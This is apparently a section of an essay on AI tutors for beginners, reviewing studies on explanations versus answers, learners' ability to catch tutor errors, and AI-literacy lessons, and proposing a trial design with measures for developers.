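In three experiments with 221 to 268 people each, participants judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat, and a later question tested the same fact with different meals. A simulated AI gave participants different kinds of help. The table shows how much they improved on the later questions, roughly as a share of the possible improvement. The comparison is with questions that the same people answered without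 AI, finding out only whether they were right.

| Help from the AI | Learning with this help | Learning without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Answer and explanation, after the person had chosen | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation with no answer | 0.34 | 0.14 |

People learned more only when the AI gave an explanation without an answer, and the researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment. People who chose a meal before seeing the AI's answer made better final choices because they could switch to that answer, but they could switch without thinking about the explanation. People who were told only that avocados contain a lot of fat had to work out for themselves which meal to choose.

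For the fence problem, the assistant could explain that a gate replaces only its own width of fence and leave the learner to write the equation. But the nutrition experiments don't show whether this would help learners catch errors, because the simulated AI was always right. The test also came within minutes. In Singh and colleagues' course, students who wrote their own hint first still missed most of the mistakes the AI's hint left out.

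An assistant can also turn its explanation into a question. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry et al., 2023), 204 people judged whether statements were logically valid. They spotted more of the flawed statements when the AI asked a question about the reasoning than when it explained the flaw or gave no help.

That AI was also always right, but a question can contain an error as easily as an explanation can. The question "If the gate takes the place of one side, how many sides still need a fence?" leads a beginner straight to x + 2y = 500, and they may trust that equation more because they worked it out themselves.

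Some people don't want to answer questions. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) tested a browser tool that highlights weak arguments in online texts and suggests questions about them. The 18 participants generally read more attentively, but some disliked the tool because it didn't fit what they were trying to do.

### Practice at finding errors

Learners could practise on worked solutions that contain mistakes, but they also have to learn to recognise correct ones. Deutsch and Oca's engineering students caught most errors but also rejected 21% of the correct solutions. If they judged 200 answers from a tutor that is wrong 1% of the time, they would reject about 43, and only about 2 of those answers would be wrong. Practice sets should therefore contain plenty of correct solutions, and learners should be told when they reject one.

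*Beyond the Perfect Assistant* (2026) presents AlgoGPT, a programming tutor with a mode for this kind of practice. The student gives instructions in ordinary English, and the tutor deliberately writes code with subtle mistakes or missing logic for the student to review. Because students in this mode can expect errors, researchers still need to show that the practice carries over to ordinary chatbots, where students get no warning that a reply is wrong.

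In workshops described in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 learners aged about 8 to 18 built and tested their own chatbots. If learners wrote vague or incoherent instructions, the software rewrote the chatbot's replies to be fluent but wrong, without telling them. The rewriting stopped once the instructions were good enough.

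Afterwards, the middle-school and high-school groups rated their awareness of AI errors higher than before (the researchers didn't survey the youngest children). The study had no control group, and a rise in self-rated awareness doesn't show that anyone got better at finding errors. Many learners still made their chatbots sound very confident. On a scale from 1 to 3, middle-school students set confidence to 2.62 on average, compared with 2.29 for high-school students.

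The design may even have taught some pupils the false lesson that a chatbot becomes accurate if you tell it to be careful. One middle-school pupil told the chatbot always to double-check its information and reported that this "helped a lot". But the software had been secretly inserting mistakes, and clearer instructions made it stop. Anyone who plants errors in a lesson should explain afterwards where they came from.

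### Lessons about AI in general

A general lesson on AI can teach pupils that chatbots make mistakes and that they should check the answers, but not the subject knowledge they need to do so, such as how a gate affects a perimeter problem. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school pupils worked with a language model on a science task, at least in the short term. This is encouraging because the finding is about what pupils did, while surveys often record only what they say they know.

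Evidence on whether knowledge of AI helps people catch errors is mixed. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, people who rated themselves as more familiar with AI terms got more questions right when the chatbot was wrong. But they may also have been more careful or better at searching. In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, people with more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others did.

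People who considered themselves familiar with a question's topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answer. The same may be true of beginners with a little experience, because the wrong answer sounds like something they half remember.

A short course on AI is probably worth the time if it gives pupils a habit of checking. To catch errors in algebra, they would also need practice with checks that work in algebra, such as putting numbers into an equation.

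### Teaching the basics or improving the tutor

Schools could teach pupils the basics before letting them use an AI tutor, so that they can better judge its answers. Developers could instead make the tutor more accurate, which helps much more with errors that come from the tutor. In the earlier estimate, cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% removed about nine-tenths of a term's false beliefs. Better checking could do the same only if beginners caught more than 90% of errors while doing their homework, which isn't realistic.

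A tutor can achieve an error rate as low as the one in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* when it is given the pupil's mistake and its likely cause in advance, but a general assistant is often given neither.

An accurate tutor does little to correct the false beliefs that learners bring with them, or to replace the practice they miss when they copy answers. Knowing the basics helps with both. A pupil who can write the perimeter of a plain rectangle can attempt the gate problem, which gives the tutor something to correct, and can add up the sides on a sketch to check the tutor's answer.

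Keeping beginners away from AI until they know the basics would remove one way of learning them. It might be better for beginners to learn the basics with an accurate, structured AI tutor, then get a general assistant once they pass a short test without help. Nobody seems to have compared this approach with unrestricted access from the start.

### A test for developers

Many benchmarks for AI tutors rate the tutor's replies. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) points out that this assumes students will follow the tutor's guidance. A good hint is useless to a student who ignores it and asks for the answer, so developers should test learners too. *Towards the effective and responsible use of imperfect NLP-generated learning content* (Li, 2025) likewise calls for impact assessments before anyone deploys learning material that may contain errors.

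A developer could randomly assign beginners to the tutor or to the same practice problems with prepared explanations, give both groups equal time, and measure the following.

| Measure | Method | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | A test without AI a week later, including problems with a new structure | The tutor group does no better than the control group |
| Calibration | A confidence rating from 0% to 100% with every answer | Learners are about as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones |
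| Error detection | A few planted errors among many correct replies | Learners miss most of the errors or reject many correct replies |
| New misconceptions | Two different problems for each common misconception, before practice and a week after | More people in the tutor group have acquired a false rule and feel sure of it |

In the fence problem, a learner would have a new misconception if they didn't leave out sides before practice but now leave them out in both a one-gate and a two-gate problem, and are at least 80% sure each time. Some people will meet this standard by chance or through ordinary practice, so the difference between the groups is the figure that matters. Learners should also explain a few answers, in case a chatbot has taught them an unusual false rule.

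The planted errors need a separate session on another topic, or they will create some of the misconceptions the developer is trying to count. They should be rare, since learners who see an error in every other reply will be unusually alert. Afterwards, the developer should tell learners about each error and explain why it is wrong.

New misconceptions may be uncommon, so the trial would have to be large. If 3% of the control group and 5% of the tutor group acquired one, the developer would need about 1,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few university researchers could recruit that many beginners, but a company with millions of users could.
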